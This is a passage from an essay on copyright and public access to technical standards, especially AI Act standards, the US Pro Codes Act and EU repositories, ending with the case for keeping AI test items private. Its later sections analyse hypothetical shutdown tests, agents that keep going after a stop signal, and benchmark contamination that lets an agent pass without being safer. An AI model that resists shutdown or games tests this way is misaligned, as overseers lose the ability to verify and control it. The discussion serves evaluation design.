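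ISO would also lose sales outside Europe. A manufacturer in Brazil that needs an ISO standard could download the identical European version for free instead of buying it. ISO might then stop letting CEN reuse its texts. Orgalim warns that failing to compensate the copyright owners could split European standards from international ones and turn the single market into "a silo". Exporters would then have to design and test their products against two sets of requirements. Orgalim thinks that, in the worst case, Europe's whole system of product rules could collapse.

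This argument is weaker for the AI Act than for most European product law, because JTC 21 has had to write much of the material itself. It still applies wherever a European AI standard repeats an ISO definition or test method, or makes an ISO document a normative reference. Readers with free access to the European text would then still lack material that only ISO or IEC could provide.

ISO and IEC are also less separate from the European bodies than the argument implies, because the national standards bodies that make up CEN are also members of ISO. They cannot change ISO's policy on their own, but they have votes and could argue for a different one. ISO and IEC already make exceptions. A report on JTC 1, their joint information technology committee, which also oversees their AI standards, found that ISO/IEC sold some content in one place and offered it free in another.

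Defenders of paid standards reply that an occasional exception loses little income, while a general rule would remove income the whole system relies on. IEC and ISO say that their national members include private and public organisations, some with government funding and some without, but that selling standards is essential to funding the system. A state-funded member could survive free access more easily than a self-financing one. Orgalim asks for a lasting way to finance free access to the legally relevant parts of harmonised standards, so its concern is that ISO and IEC get paid, whether by readers or by someone else.

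### Adopting a text should not take it from its owner

ANSI argues that a standard is the property of the organisation that developed it, and that anyone who wants to use it should pay a fair price, just as a manufacturer pays for a part that goes into its product. Copyright Alliance's *ASTM v. UpCodes is a Troubling Misapplication of Warhol’s Transformative Use Clarifications* compares standards to textbooks, which publishers would eventually stop producing if universities could demand them for free. The article criticises UpCodes, a for-profit website that posted ASTM standards without permission and that ASTM has so far failed to stop in court. UpCodes attracts visitors with free standards and then sells them subscriptions, so in the Copyright Alliance's view it profits from work that ASTM paid for.

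Ending copyright when a government adopts a standard would also penalise good work, because legislatures are more likely to adopt useful standards. A standards body would therefore lose the income from its best documents. Gesmer and Updegrove (2026), in *IBR and Fair Use*, worry that American courts have underestimated the threat to the relationship between standards bodies and governments, and want Congress to step in.

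Standards bodies disagree about how far this property right should extend. The Copyright Alliance supports the Pro Codes Act, an American bill that would preserve copyright in an adopted standard but require its owner to make the adopted parts free to read online. ASME (2026), an American society of mechanical engineers that publishes standards, objects that the bill would force non-profit organisations to give away their copyrighted work. ASTM and IEEE also oppose the bill, according to ASME's *Leading Engineering Societies Urge Congress to Stop Pro Codes Act*.

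Librarians oppose the same bill because it would protect copyright too much. *Library Copyright Alliance Testifies Against Pro Codes Act* reports that the group's lawyer, Jonathan Band, testified that courts treat government edicts as public property. Kupferschmid answers that this rule covers what officials write as part of their job, and that private standards bodies have no power to make law. He may be right about authorship, but a builder who can be fined for breaking a rule needs to read it, whoever wrote it. The comparisons with parts and textbooks also fail here, because manufacturers and universities can usually choose a different part or textbook but can't choose a different law.

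Governments also do not always adopt standards against their owners' wishes. The International Center for Law & Economics' *The Curious Overlap of Standards Settings and Copyright Protection* (2025) distinguishes standards bodies that rely on voluntary sales from those that also lobby for their standards to become law. An organisation that has lobbied for this has little reason to complain when it happens. CEN and CENELEC are writing the AI Act standards at the Commission's request, so they have known from the start what legal role the texts would play. ASTM has a stronger complaint in Philadelphia, where its standards became binding through another publisher's code.

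The property argument would be strongest if a government took an AI testing method from a company that had never offered it for public use. Suppose a small laboratory spends four years developing a procedure for checking whether a model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. A state then makes the procedure compulsory, and a larger competitor reprints the manual. The laboratory has lost its main asset, and other laboratories will learn to keep their methods secret. The state could avoid this by buying the rights before it passes the law, which would compensate the owner and let everyone read the rule. It would then have to keep paying the laboratory to revise the procedure as models change.

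## The case for standards that anyone may read, copy and adapt

Public.Resource.Org, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, an American digital-rights group) and several press and library organisations argue that a standard becomes part of the law once a law relies on it. They want people to be able to copy, translate and build on it as freely as a statute. Defenders of sales instead treat a standard as a product whose owner may set the price. Most of the arguments for free access come from disputes over American building and product codes, and some apply to AI better than others.

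### People should be able to find out what the law requires

Courts do not accept ignorance of the law as an excuse, because they assume that people could have looked the law up. In a brief to an American appeals court, Library Futures Institute (2022), a non-profit that campaigns for libraries' digital rights, argued that due process therefore requires public access to any standard that lawmakers have adopted. The institute accepted that the constitution requires lawmakers only to enact and publish the law. When lawmakers incorporate a standard by reference, however, they enact a rule but leave a private organisation to decide who may publish it.

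The cost of standards adds up because few people need only one. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2025) found that ASTM's toy safety standard cost $125, up from $76 in 2015. Malamud (2014), the founder of Public.Resource.Org, testified to Congress that a chief building inspector in California spent $30,000 on each new cycle of codes and still could not afford enough copies for his staff.

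Even courts have struggled to obtain standards. EFF's *Amicus Brief of Electronic Frontier Foundation, iFixit, Inc., and Public Knowledge* (2024) describes a 2017 dispute that depended on a safety code. The Indiana Supreme Court could not obtain the code because of the publisher's restrictions, and eventually found a copy that Public.Resource.Org had posted online. In an earlier case, a company relied on the 1987 edition of a standard in Rhode Island's building code. Its lawyers could find only the 2000 edition, and the trial judge could not find the 1987 edition either. The company lost because it had not proved what the rule was.

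The company in Rhode Island needed someone to have kept a copy of the old edition, so a lower price would not have helped. Publishers have little reason to keep an edition available once they stop selling it. Malamud reported that a trade association told his organisation, Public.Resource.Org, to take down a 1985 manual on testing air ducts. The association no longer sold the manual, but a federal rule still required people to follow it. The association backed down after Public.Resource.Org went to court.

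Old editions will matter for AI too. If a job applicant sues in 2031 over software that rejected her in 2028, the court may need the edition that applied in 2028. Libraries can preserve old editions more safely if they may copy them without asking the publisher.

### The people a standard protects also need to read it

Malamud told Congress that a homeowner should be able to check an electrician's work against the electrical code, and that a factory worker should be able to look up the rules on ventilation. The NAACP, an American civil-rights organisation, runs a programme in which volunteers help tenants in disputes with their landlords. Dorsen and Morrow point out in *NAACP to the D.C. Circuit* that these volunteers may have to pay for a standard before they can find out whether it contains anything useful.

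ASTM says it gives free copies to people who tell it they could not otherwise get access. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press objects that people first have to know they can ask, and that the public often learns about a rule because a journalist has read it. EFF reported in 2026 that the appeals court in the UpCodes case was not persuaded by ASTM's offer either.

Standards bodies also argue that few people outside an industry want to read technical documents. When Malamud put American companies' financial filings online, the Securities and Exchange Commission likewise told him that the public had no interest in them, but so many people used the service that the agency later took it over. A quality-management standard will attract fewer readers than company accounts, but one union official or reporter who reads it can inform thousands of others.

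Outside readers are also a check on the committee. Makers of steel conduit, the piping that protects electrical wires, once packed a meeting with recruits to keep plastic conduit out of the US National Electrical Code. In the resulting case, the US Supreme Court in 1988 described the people who impose the code as "unaccountable to the public" and noted that many had a financial interest in restraining competition. Anyone who read the finished code could have seen that it left out plastic conduit, though they could not have learned from it how that happened.

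### Critics need more than short quotations

Copyright law usually lets people quote a few sentences, which is enough to criticize a badly worded clause but not to show that a standard leaves something out. Suppose a researcher believes that a committee weakened its rules on human oversight between the public draft and the final version. The clearest evidence would be the two texts side by side with the changes marked, but publishing that comparison would mean reproducing large parts of both.

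US fair use law might allow this, but the researcher could not be sure without going to court. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press quotes a Supreme Court warning that such uncertainty makes "the less bold among us" think twice before using legal texts. Clear permission to copy would remove that uncertainty.

The press is divided on this issue. The News/Media Alliance, a trade group whose members also depend on copyright, filed a brief supporting ASTM, according to the group's *News/ Media Alliance and AAP File Joint-Amicus Brief in ASTM v. UpCodes*. It took no position on whether UpCodes had made fair use of the standards, but it thought the lower court had made errors that could affect other copyright owners.

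### Useful versions of a standard require copying

Public.Resource.Org retyped California's 2010 building codes as web pages. It converted the formulas into a format that software can read aloud and redrew most of the diagrams so that they stay sharp at any size. It also released Chicago's laws as bulk data, which another non-profit used to build a website that was easier to navigate and had a permanent link for every section. The Chicago volunteers could do this because the city welcomed it, whereas anyone who did the same with a paywalled standard would risk a lawsuit.

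Blind readers particularly need converted texts. *Accessibility Review of Standard Developing Organizations Reading Rooms* (Bahram, 2022) examined 11 sites where standards bodies let people read adopted standards for free. It found problems that could shut out people who use screen readers or navigate with a keyboard or switch instead of a mouse.

Copying can also help companies enter a market. Ducato (2023), in *Why Harmonised Standards Should Be Open*, notes that the European bodies waived copyright in some standards for medical equipment during the COVID-19 pandemic so that more manufacturers could make safe products. She thinks the same benefits would be worth having outside an emergency.

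Supporters of open standards tend to overstate this argument when they apply it to compliance software. If a standard requires a system to keep its logs for six months, a programmer can write a tool that checks the age of the logs without copying the standard's wording. The programmer needs permission only to show users the clause or to publish the whole standard in machine-readable form for other tools.

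AI tools make permission to copy more important, because an engineer may want to give a model a standard and ask where a product falls short of it. Wyber (2026), in *Apply AI?*, reports that publishers' contracts with universities increasingly restrict this kind of use, even for texts the university has paid to read. Wyber is writing about research material, but a standards body could put the same restriction in its licence.

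### Why the wording matters more for AI

Before the AI Act, European product standards dealt mainly with safety, and nobody had used them to show compliance with fundamental rights. Gornet and Maxwell argue that standards cannot settle whether a system violates someone's rights, because that depends on the context and is for a judge to decide. If they are right, people will need to challenge systems that comply with the standard, and they will need to know which questions the standard did not settle.

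A hypothetical standard for CV-sorting software requires the provider to compare how often the software shortlists men versus women, and younger versus older people. The provider tests its software on 400 equally qualified applicants.

| Applicants | Shortlisted | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 younger men | 20 | 20% |
| 100 younger women | 40 | 40% |
| 100 older men | 40 | 40% |
| 100 older women | 20 | 20% |

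The software shortlists 60 of the 200 men and 60 of the 200 women. It also shortlists 60 of the 200 younger applicants and 60 of the 200 older ones. It passes both tests, even though an older woman is half as likely to be shortlisted as an older man. A statistician who read the clause would soon see that it should also require the provider to test combinations of age and sex.

An older woman whose application the software rejected could use that analysis to challenge the provider's presumption of conformity. She could argue that the provider ran the standard's tests but that those tests could not have detected the discrimination against her. Ducato notes that a paywall makes the presumption harder to rebut.

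Similarly, a standard on human oversight might require that a person be able to overrule the software, but not that the person have enough time to read each case. Nurses, caseworkers and recruiters are well placed to notice this omission, but most of them do not sit on standards committees.

### What free-to-reuse terms permit

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is a federal work, so it has no copyright in the United States and anyone there can translate or sell it without a licence. The government can still claim copyright abroad, and a federal document may include material that belongs to someone else, so a German company, for example, should check the terms before publishing an adapted version.

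The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the standards that computers use to communicate online, licenses its documents so that anyone may copy and distribute them in full, translate them, or reproduce unmodified parts with a credit. Programmers may also change the code in the documents and build it into their products, but outsiders may not publish a modified version of the text.

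A standards body can also use a ready-made open licence. Ducato's article uses one, Creative Commons Attribution 4.0, which lets anyone share and adapt a work in any format if they credit the author, link to the licence and say whether they have made changes. A "share-alike" version also requires anyone who publishes an adaptation to offer it on the same terms. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, uses that version for its list of the main security risks in applications built on large language models.

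EU legislation is generally free to reuse for commercial and non-commercial purposes, but printing a private standard in the Official Journal does not always make the standard free to reuse. Ducato gives the example of international accounting standards, which a private board writes and the EU prints in full. The EU allows people to reproduce them within the European Economic Area, but the board keeps its rights elsewhere. ETSI's harmonised standards are free to read on its website, but reproducing them requires ETSI's permission.

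In *Testimony of Jonathan Band on Behalf of the Library Copyright Alliance*, Band (2026) proposes that American agencies print standards in their regulations. He says agencies began naming standards instead of printing them largely to save paper, which no longer matters online. Under his plan, an agency would first ask the standards body for a free licence. If the body refused, the agency could pay for a licence, use the text without permission and pay compensation, or work with a different body. Copyright in the adopted part would then end.

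Band expects most standards bodies to agree, because they want governments to adopt their work. This seems optimistic, given how strongly ASME has opposed a bill that would only require it to make adopted standards free to read. If many bodies refused, his plan would cost taxpayers more than he suggests.

### Could altered copies pass for the real standard?

Open licences offer some protection against altered copies. Someone who publishes an altered Creative Commons text without disclosing the changes, or who publishes a modified IETF text, can face a copyright claim. A forger could ignore these terms, as they could ordinary copyright.

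Honest mistakes are more likely than forgery. A volunteer who retypes hundreds of pages may leave out the word "not". Public.Resource.Org posts scans of the original codes as well as its retyped versions, so readers can check one against the other. A standards body could do better by publishing an official machine-readable version, so that volunteers wouldn't have to retype the text.

The Creative Commons licence still allows adaptations that are accurately labelled but weaker than the original. A standards body could prevent these by adopting the IETF's terms, but those terms would also stop a hospital association from publishing a version adapted to medical AI.

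### Is a voluntary standard really law?

Most AI standards are voluntary, so defenders of sales can argue that they are not laws the public has a right to read. Gornet and Maxwell's doubts about how free companies are to ignore harmonised standards partly answer this objection. Whatever choice companies have also belongs to them alone. A job applicant cannot decide whether the provider of CV-sorting software uses the standard, but she has to deal with the presumption of conformity if it does. Alexandru Soroiu's *The Fall of The Great Paywall for EU Harmonised Standards* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) argues that giving manufacturers access is not enough, because these standards also have legal effects for individuals.

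The objection holds for standards with no legal role, and leading campaigners largely accept this. Malamud told Congress that he would respect copyright in an annotated legal code if a company had produced it independently of the state. Band's claim covers only the parts of a standard that a law has adopted, not the explanatory material around them. The public gains no legal claim to read ISO/IEC 42001 when a company follows it simply to improve its management. Free copying might still help critics and programmers, but ISO could reasonably answer that the same is true of many textbooks.

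A voluntary standard can also gain legal weight when a company promises to follow it. If a developer says in its safety framework under California's SB 53 that it follows ISO/IEC 42001, the state may have to consult that standard to decide whether the developer has broken the law. The argument about notice then applies to the clauses the developer has promised to follow, even though no legislature chose them.

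## The case for free reading with copyright kept

A compromise between selling a standard and letting anyone copy it is to make standards that have legal effect free for everyone to read. The standards body keeps its copyright and still sells copies that people can print, mark up and pass to colleagues.

The compromise relies on readers having different needs. A job applicant rejected by CV-sorting software may want to check one clause once, while the engineers who built the software will work with the whole standard for months. If the free version is good enough for the applicant but not for the engineers, the applicant can read the rule and the standards body keeps its customers.

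CEN and CENELEC have justified paywalls by arguing that free standards are not financially possible, but they have moved towards allowing free reading. In response to the Commission's single market strategy, CEN and CENELEC (2025) wrote of "embracing free readability" of harmonised standards while upholding copyright.

The difficulty is that the free version has to be worse than the paid one, or engineers will stop buying copies. The standards body therefore has a reason to make the free version awkward to use, and much of the argument in the US and Europe is about how awkward it should be allowed to be.

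### What "reasonably available" means in American law

American federal agencies normally have to print their rules in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. Under the Freedom of Information Act, nobody may suffer for breaking a rule that an agency should have printed there but did not, unless they actually knew about it. Congress made an exception for incorporation by reference, which lets an outside document count as printed if it is "reasonably available to the class of persons affected" and the Director of the Federal Register approves.

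The director's rules, in part 51 of title 1 of the Code of Federal Regulations, require the document to be usable as well as available. Approval covers only one edition, so later revisions do not automatically become law. The agency must deposit a copy for public inspection, so anyone who can travel to Washington can read it. Since 2015, agencies publishing a rule have also had to summarise the document and explain how people can get it.

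In 2012 a group led by law professors petitioned the Office of the Federal Register to define "reasonably available" as free to read online. The office declined, so a standard that costs several hundred dollars can still count as reasonably available.

The phrase "class of persons affected" can also be read in two ways. Suppose a federal agency made a standard for CV-sorting software compulsory, and the standard cost $300. That price is no obstacle if the people affected are only the companies that sell the software, but it is a serious one if they include everyone whose application the software ranks. The second reading fits the ordinary meaning of the words better, since the rule plainly affects a person whom the software rejects.

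In a law signed in January 2012, Congress barred the pipeline safety regulator from adopting standards unless the public could read them free on a website. The next year Congress postponed the rule and dropped the requirement that the free access be on a website. The regulator still persuaded all but one of the standards bodies it relied on to let people view their standards for free. So a regulator can negotiate free reading, at least when standards bodies want their standards to stay in its rules, though one refusal left a gap.

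The federal test does not apply to state and city laws, so it does not help a builder in Philadelphia or a company in Texas that follows a paid framework in order to use the state's AI defence.

### What a reading room lets people do

Many standards bodies have responded to demand for access by opening free online reading rooms. A reader typically creates an account, accepts terms of use and reads the standard in a viewer that blocks printing and saving. ANSI runs such a portal for several organisations, which has included ISO and IEC standards incorporated into US federal regulations. ISO and IEC have therefore already accepted free reading of some of their standards once those standards have legal force.

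A federal appeals court in Washington said in 2023 that readers of the publishers' sites could not search, print or download the text, or enlarge it without blurring it. It also said they often saw only part of a page and had to scroll sideways to finish a line. Bahram's 2022 review found barriers for people who use screen readers.

These faults are a serious problem for a tenant searching a 200-page code for the answer to a question about one stairwell, and less of a problem for someone who already knows which clause to read. But the court was describing what publishers had chosen to offer, and a legislature that requires free reading can also require a decent viewer.

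### The Pro Codes Act

The Pro Codes Act would let standards keep their copyright only if they are free to read. Its Senate sponsors, two Democrats and two Republicans, introduced the current version on 19 March 2026. In *Senators Coons, Cornyn, colleagues introduce Pro Codes Act* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2026), they present it as a way to both protect safety standards and improve access to them.

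Once a standards body learns that a law has incorporated its standard, the bill gives it a reasonable period to put the incorporated parts online for free. PolicyRisk's *Pro Codes Act of 2026* (2026), a summary of the bill, adds that the online version must have a searchable table of contents and index. It must also meet Section 508, the federal accessibility rules for people with disabilities. The body may ask readers to open an account, but the bill limits what it can do with their personal data.

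Free access need not be convenient. *Copyright in Standards Incorporated by Reference into Law* (2025), a Congressional Research Service briefing for legislators on the House version, explains that standards bodies would not have to allow printing or downloading. They could also require readers to accept terms and conditions first.

Enforcement looks weak too. According to PolicyRisk, anyone who claims that a standards body has broken the conditions must prove it. Suppose a charity for blind people finds that an online reading room does not work with screen readers. The penalty is that the publisher loses its copyright, so the charity may have to post its own copy of the standard, wait for the publisher to sue and then prove that the reading room falls short. Few charities would take that risk over one standard. A regulator that could inspect the reading room and order repairs would help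 blind readers more.

Supporters include the Copyright Alliance and the International Code Council, which already lets people read its building codes online. The bill would require them to give away little more than they already do, and would assure them of protection from competitors and campaigners who copy adopted standards.

Supporters of free copying believe the public already has the right to copy standards that have become law. *Congress Wants To Put The Law Behind A Paywall. Again* (2026), an article reposted on TagTeam, argues that the bill would override a series of court decisions supporting that right. If that reading of the cases is right, the bill would replace the public's right to copy these standards with permission only to read them.

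Some copyright owners object for the opposite reason. Venneri, ASME's general counsel, told a House subcommittee that the bill imposes a single rule on organisations with very different finances and "systematically advantages certain business models". This is plausible. If thousands of contractors carry a publisher's codes on building sites, the publisher can let people read them online and still sell handbooks, training and software. But a society whose standard has a few hundred specialist buyers may lose many of them to a free viewer, because a specialist who needs two pages has no reason to pay for 300.

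The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) objects more generally that the bill would turn a property right into "a conditional license revocable at the government's whim". That overstates the danger, since a standards body could keep its copyright by running an adequate website. But a body that never sought to have its standard adopted could also have to run one. Congress could pay for the website, or apply the requirement only to bodies that ask governments to adopt their work.

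Others want the bill changed. *An Updated Pro Codes Act*, a note in the *Columbia Law Review*, argues for a modified version with more provisions on access. Gesmer and Updegrove, who want Congress to protect standards bodies, also think the bill needs fixing before it passes. Full-text search, printing for personal use and a clear right to quote would be obvious additions, and none would let a competitor republish the standard.

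Members have introduced the bill in several Congresses without success, as IPWatchdog's *As ‘Pro Codes Act’ is Reintroduced, Opponents Warn of Threats to Standards* (2026) recounts. In July 2024 an earlier version won a majority of House votes but fell short of the two-thirds that the fast-track procedure required. The House subcommittee held its hearing on 21 April 2026, and several organisations repeated their opposition the same day, according to ASME's *SDOs, Experts Agree* (2026). The Senate sent its version to the Judiciary Committee on the day it was introduced, and Congress Docket's *Pro Codes Act of 2026* (2026) recorded no further step by June. If this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 without passing the bill, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

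If passed, the Pro Codes Act would change little for AI at first, because American AI laws mostly refer to NIST documents that are already free. It would matter if a federal or state regulator made a private AI standard compulsory. It would not make ISO/IEC 42001 free to read just because a developer promised in its safety framework to follow it, since no law has adopted the standard.

### Europe's reading platform and Slovenia's head start

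European law has so far required much less. The law in force, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012), requires national standards bodies to make standards easier for small firms to use. The ways it suggests include free abstracts and reduced prices. A start-up reading an abstract of EN 18286 learns that the standard covers quality management, which is already clear from the title.

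The pressure for change came from rulings by the EU's highest court, which have made it harder to keep the text of harmonised standards from the public. In 2024 the European Commission invited bids for an online platform where people could read the standards. In March 2026 Guillaume Roty, the head of the Commission's standards policy unit, told a hearing that under those rulings standards should be "public, free, and accessible", according to highlights from the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC, 2026).

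Slovenia funded free copies on request without waiting for a European platform. Any other government could do the same now, because the arrangement needs a budget and an agreement with the national standards body but no European legislation. It also lets the owner keep the copyright, which avoids the argument over taking property.

A country-by-country approach has drawbacks. Slovenia has only about two million people, and a government with a larger market would have to replace more lost sales. Access on request also favours people who know they can ask, which was the Reporters Committee's complaint about ASTM's free copies. A right that depends on a ministry's annual budget can disappear when that budget is cut. The AI Act applies equally in Ljubljana and Lisbon, so it is hard to justify letting a worker read the rules for free in one city but charging for them in the other.

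### The Commission's proposal of October 2026

On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed a new regulation to replace the 2012 one. Most of it concerns speed. *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (EUbusiness, 2026) reports that the Commission wants clearer deadlines for the standards it requests, and expects its changes to cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four. The proposal would also write the court's rulings on access into legislation, giving the public free access, through dedicated repositories, to standards developed under EU law.

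For AI, this would cover far more than the Pro Codes Act does. The repositories are meant for standards that the Commission requested, which include the ones JTC 21 is writing but not ISO/IEC 42001.

How much readers gain will depend on details, such as timing, that the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have to agree on. EN 18286 gained legal effect about 11 weeks after CEN and CENELEC announced its publication. If a repository received each standard only when it was cited in the Official Journal, companies that bought a copy would have a similar head start over critics and poorer competitors. Making the text free to read on publication would remove that advantage.

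Omitting the ISO and IEC documents that European standards list as normative references would leave a larger gap in the repositories. ISO and IEC have accepted view-only access for incorporated standards in the United States, which weakens any claim that they cannot allow it. But European standards reproduce their texts on a much larger scale, so ISO and IEC have more income at stake in Europe.

A single European site would be simpler for readers and easier to inspect for accessibility than separate national ones. If each national standards body ran its own repository, Europe could end up with more than 30 reading rooms, each with its own account, viewer and terms. Language is a problem either way. The AI Act is available in all 24 official EU languages, but CEN issues its standards in English, French and German and leaves other translations to its national members. A free standard on human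 oversight would therefore help a Greek nurse less than a German one if it had not been translated into Greek.

Free access also has to be funded. Three groups that represent small businesses and builders responded within two days, and EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026) carries their statement. They warn that free availability will add costs for parts of the system, and that the money must not come out of the support that lets experts from small firms sit on committees. The worry is fair, because a start-up that saves 150 euros on a standard is worse off if it loses the only committee member who would have objected to a test that costs 50,000 euros to run. Legislators could avoid this conflict by funding the repositories separately.

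The same groups see benefits in the proposal. Jean-Christophe Repon, president of the European Builders Confederation, expects machine-readable formats to make standards easier to find and apply on site. Construction alone has around 600 harmonised standards.

OpenForum Europe, a group that promotes open technology, welcomed the proposal and expects open-source organisations to benefit. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026), which sets out the group's view, lists access to harmonised standards among the problems that built up under the old law. The Commission would also make more use of technical specifications from organisations outside CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. Some of those organisations already publish their work for free, so this part of the proposal could widen access without a repository. The small-business groups fear that relying on outside organisations too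 readily would fragment the system.

Negotiations are at an early stage. The Dutch government sent its parliament a note on the proposal on 16 November, and 1848.nl's *Fiche* (2026) shows that ministers will handle it in the Competitiveness Council. On 3 December, the small-business groups published SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), in which they support the aims and ask for stronger representation. EU laws of this size often take well over a year to pass. Providers of recruitment software may therefore have to use paid copies of the standards to prepare for the AI Act's December 2027 deadline, even if the repositories eventually open.

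### One firm, three clauses

The example of a hypothetical six-person firm that sells CV-sorting software shows what free reading does and doesn't give people. The firm wants to compare the clauses on training data in three harmonised standards: one on quality management and two future ones on data governance and risk management. It then wants to load the clauses into a tool that checks every new version of its software.

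Reading the clauses for free saves the firm perhaps a few hundred euros and lets it start the same morning. It first has to find the clauses it needs. A searchable table of contents will lead it to a heading such as "Data quality", but only a full-text search would find a sentence about training data in a clause on suppliers.

An engineer can then open the three standards side by side and take notes. Comparing three clauses this way is tedious but quick. The firm cannot print or send the pages, so if it wants its lawyer to comment, the lawyer has to open an account and find the same clauses again. A blind engineer can do the work only if the site supplies real text instead of pictures of pages. This creates a conflict for the publisher, because text that a screen reader can read aloud can usually be copied too.

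The Pro Codes Act sets out a minimum to measure this against, although it would apply only to standards in American law.

| What the firm needs | What the bill would require |
| --- | --- |
| Read the incorporated clauses | Yes, at no charge |
| Find a topic | A searchable table of contents and index |
| Use a screen reader | Yes, under the Section 508 accessibility rules |
| Print or download pages | No |
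| Load the wording into a tool | No; the publisher keeps its copyright |

Free reading helps least with the checking tool. The firm can write its own check for a required record of training data sources, but it needs permission to copy the clause itself into the tool. It probably also needs permission to give all three standards to an AI model and ask where they overlap. EU copyright law lets people run automated analysis on works they can lawfully read, but the owner can opt out, and a publisher that blocks printing will probably do so.

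Buying the standards would not necessarily solve this. Under a licence like ISO's, a firm that had bought all three could read and search them but would still need permission for the tool. Small software firms need a separate licence for machine use at a price they can afford, and free reading does not provide one.

Six people could manage to rewrite three clauses by hand, but not several hundred requirements across all ten areas of the AI Act standards. They could also leave out an exception each time they rewrote a rule, and the tool would go out of date without warning when a standards body amended a clause.

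Standards bodies could fix part of this without giving up their copyright. A repository could give each clause a permanent link and publish a free, machine-readable list of clause numbers, titles and amendment dates. The firm's tool could then flag a missing record, link the engineer to the official wording and alert her when it changed.

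## The case for keeping some safety material private

The College Board, which runs the SAT university entrance test in the United States, publishes detailed test specifications and studies of how well scores predict students' later grades, but keeps its current questions confidential. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues call for tests of AI systems to do the same. AI companies and certifiers often keep much more than the questions private, and they have better reasons for withholding some material than others.

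The hypothetical Agent Shutdown Standard contains or relies on four kinds of material.

| Kind of material | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Requirement: what a system or company must achieve | The agent must stop within two seconds in at least 65% of scenarios |
| Test method: how to check the requirement | How the tester chooses scenarios, sends the stop signal and times the response |
| Test items: the individual questions or scenarios | The 400 scenarios themselves |
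| Evidence: the developer's record of how its system performed | Logs of each attempt, including those in which the agent kept going |

### Speed, investment and attackers

A company that owns a standard can change it without waiting for a committee. The auditing firm Sensiba reports that AIUC-1, a privately owned standard for AI agents, is updated quarterly. The European standard EN 18286, by contrast, came out more than three years after the European Commission's first request. Attacks on AI agents change within months, so by the time a committee finishes a test, it may no longer catch current attacks.

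This speed comes from having a single owner, though, and doesn't depend on secrecy. A company could post each new edition online the day it took effect, as NIST does.

Private owners also want to recover their costs, and a laboratory that has spent years developing a test doesn't want a competitor to copy it. That is a fair reason to protect a method, although a patent would let the laboratory publish the method and still charge for its use. The need to recover costs hardly justifies hiding a requirement, because a certifier earns money from testing and certificates and has to show its clients the requirements anyway.

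The security argument is stronger. If a developer's report explains that its monitoring software misses instructions hidden in images, attackers will know to hide them there. Publishing a detailed method for testing whether a model can help make a biological weapon might also be dangerous. But knowing that a company must monitor its agents isn't enough to evade the monitoring.

### How test items leak into training data

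Developers train large language models on text from much of the internet. If someone posts a test online, its questions may end up in the training data, along with papers and forum posts that give the answers, a problem researchers call contamination. A model trained on this material can then reproduce the right answers without being able to solve similar problems.

Truong and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, solved all ten older problems from the programming contest site Codeforces but none of the ten recent ones. The sample is small, but such a large gap is hard to explain without memorisation. Professional evaluators face the same risk. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, acknowledges that about 34% of the tasks in its HCAST test set have public solutions, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*.

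Suppose an agent stops in time in 60% of the situations that the Agent Shutdown Standard is meant to cover. On 400 new scenarios, it would stop in about 240 and fail, because the pass mark is 65%. If 100 of the scenarios had leaked and the agent had learned to stop in all of them, it would still stop in only 60% of the other 300, or about 180, but its total would rise to 280, or 70%. It would pass, although it would be no safer in any situation outside the leaked 100. A leak of 50 scenarios would have been enough for it to pass.

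A developer can obtain hidden test items without intending to cheat. When a model runs on the developer's servers, the tester has to send every item there, and the developer may store them. Truong and colleagues think this makes AI tests harder to protect than school exams, because students remember few of the questions. Testers therefore have to keep replacing their hidden items or limit how often a developer can have its model tested.

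Some researchers would rather publish all test material and keep adding new questions. They argue that secrecy can conceal bias and favours companies with privileged access. Stanford's HELM project publishes its prompts, the models' answers and its scoring code, so anyone can find a badly written question. This openness suits research, but a developer has much more reason to train for a test if passing it brings a legal benefit.

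NIST has long used hidden data to test face recognition software. It publishes its protocols and detailed results, including error rates and differences between demographic groups. It keeps the test images secret, often even after an evaluation ends. Companies accept the results partly because NIST doesn't sell a competing product.

### AILuminate: published rules and hidden prompts

AILuminate is a set of tests owned by MLCommons, a consortium of companies and researchers. Its safety test checks how chatbots respond to prompts in 12 hazard categories, such as violent crime, privacy and self-harm. MLCommons publishes an assessment standard that defines the hazards and which answers count as violations. For each language, it also publishes 12,000 practice prompts and keeps another 12,000 prompts private, according to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*.

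According to MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard*, several suppliers wrote the test prompts, which MLCommons then split into a public practice set and a hidden official set. This lets developers learn what the official test is like without seeing its contents. The split also helps detect contamination. If a chatbot does much better on the practice prompts than on the hidden ones, its developer has probably trained it on the practice set.

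According to MLCommons' *Technical Users*, a developer that has practised offline with open-source scoring software can then take an online practice test, which uses MLCommons' private scoring software and a random selection of about half the full prompt set. The developer may use the results internally but may not publish them under MLCommons' name, so it can't advertise the best of 20 practice runs as an official grade. MLCommons runs the official test itself, with the complete secret set, and publishes an overall grade and a grade for each hazard.

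The online practice test could weaken the secrecy that the official test relies on. Suppose MLCommons drew a new random half of the hidden prompts for each practice run. A developer that stored every prompt it saw could expect to have three-quarters of the set after two runs and about 97% after five. Using the same half every time would limit exposure to 50% of the set.

Outsiders also can't check whether the private scoring software applies the published rules correctly. If it misclassified a polite refusal as a harmful answer, the error would affect every grade. MLCommons could guard against this by letting an independent laboratory run the software on answers that people have already graded.

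### AIUC-1: one company in several roles

AIUC-1 is a certification for AI agents owned by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed start-up that launched it in 2025. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* describes more than 50 controls in six areas: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. An auditor reviews the agent's code, settings and logs. AIUC then does the technical testing, which includes thousands of adversarial prompts, and repeats it every quarter between annual audits.

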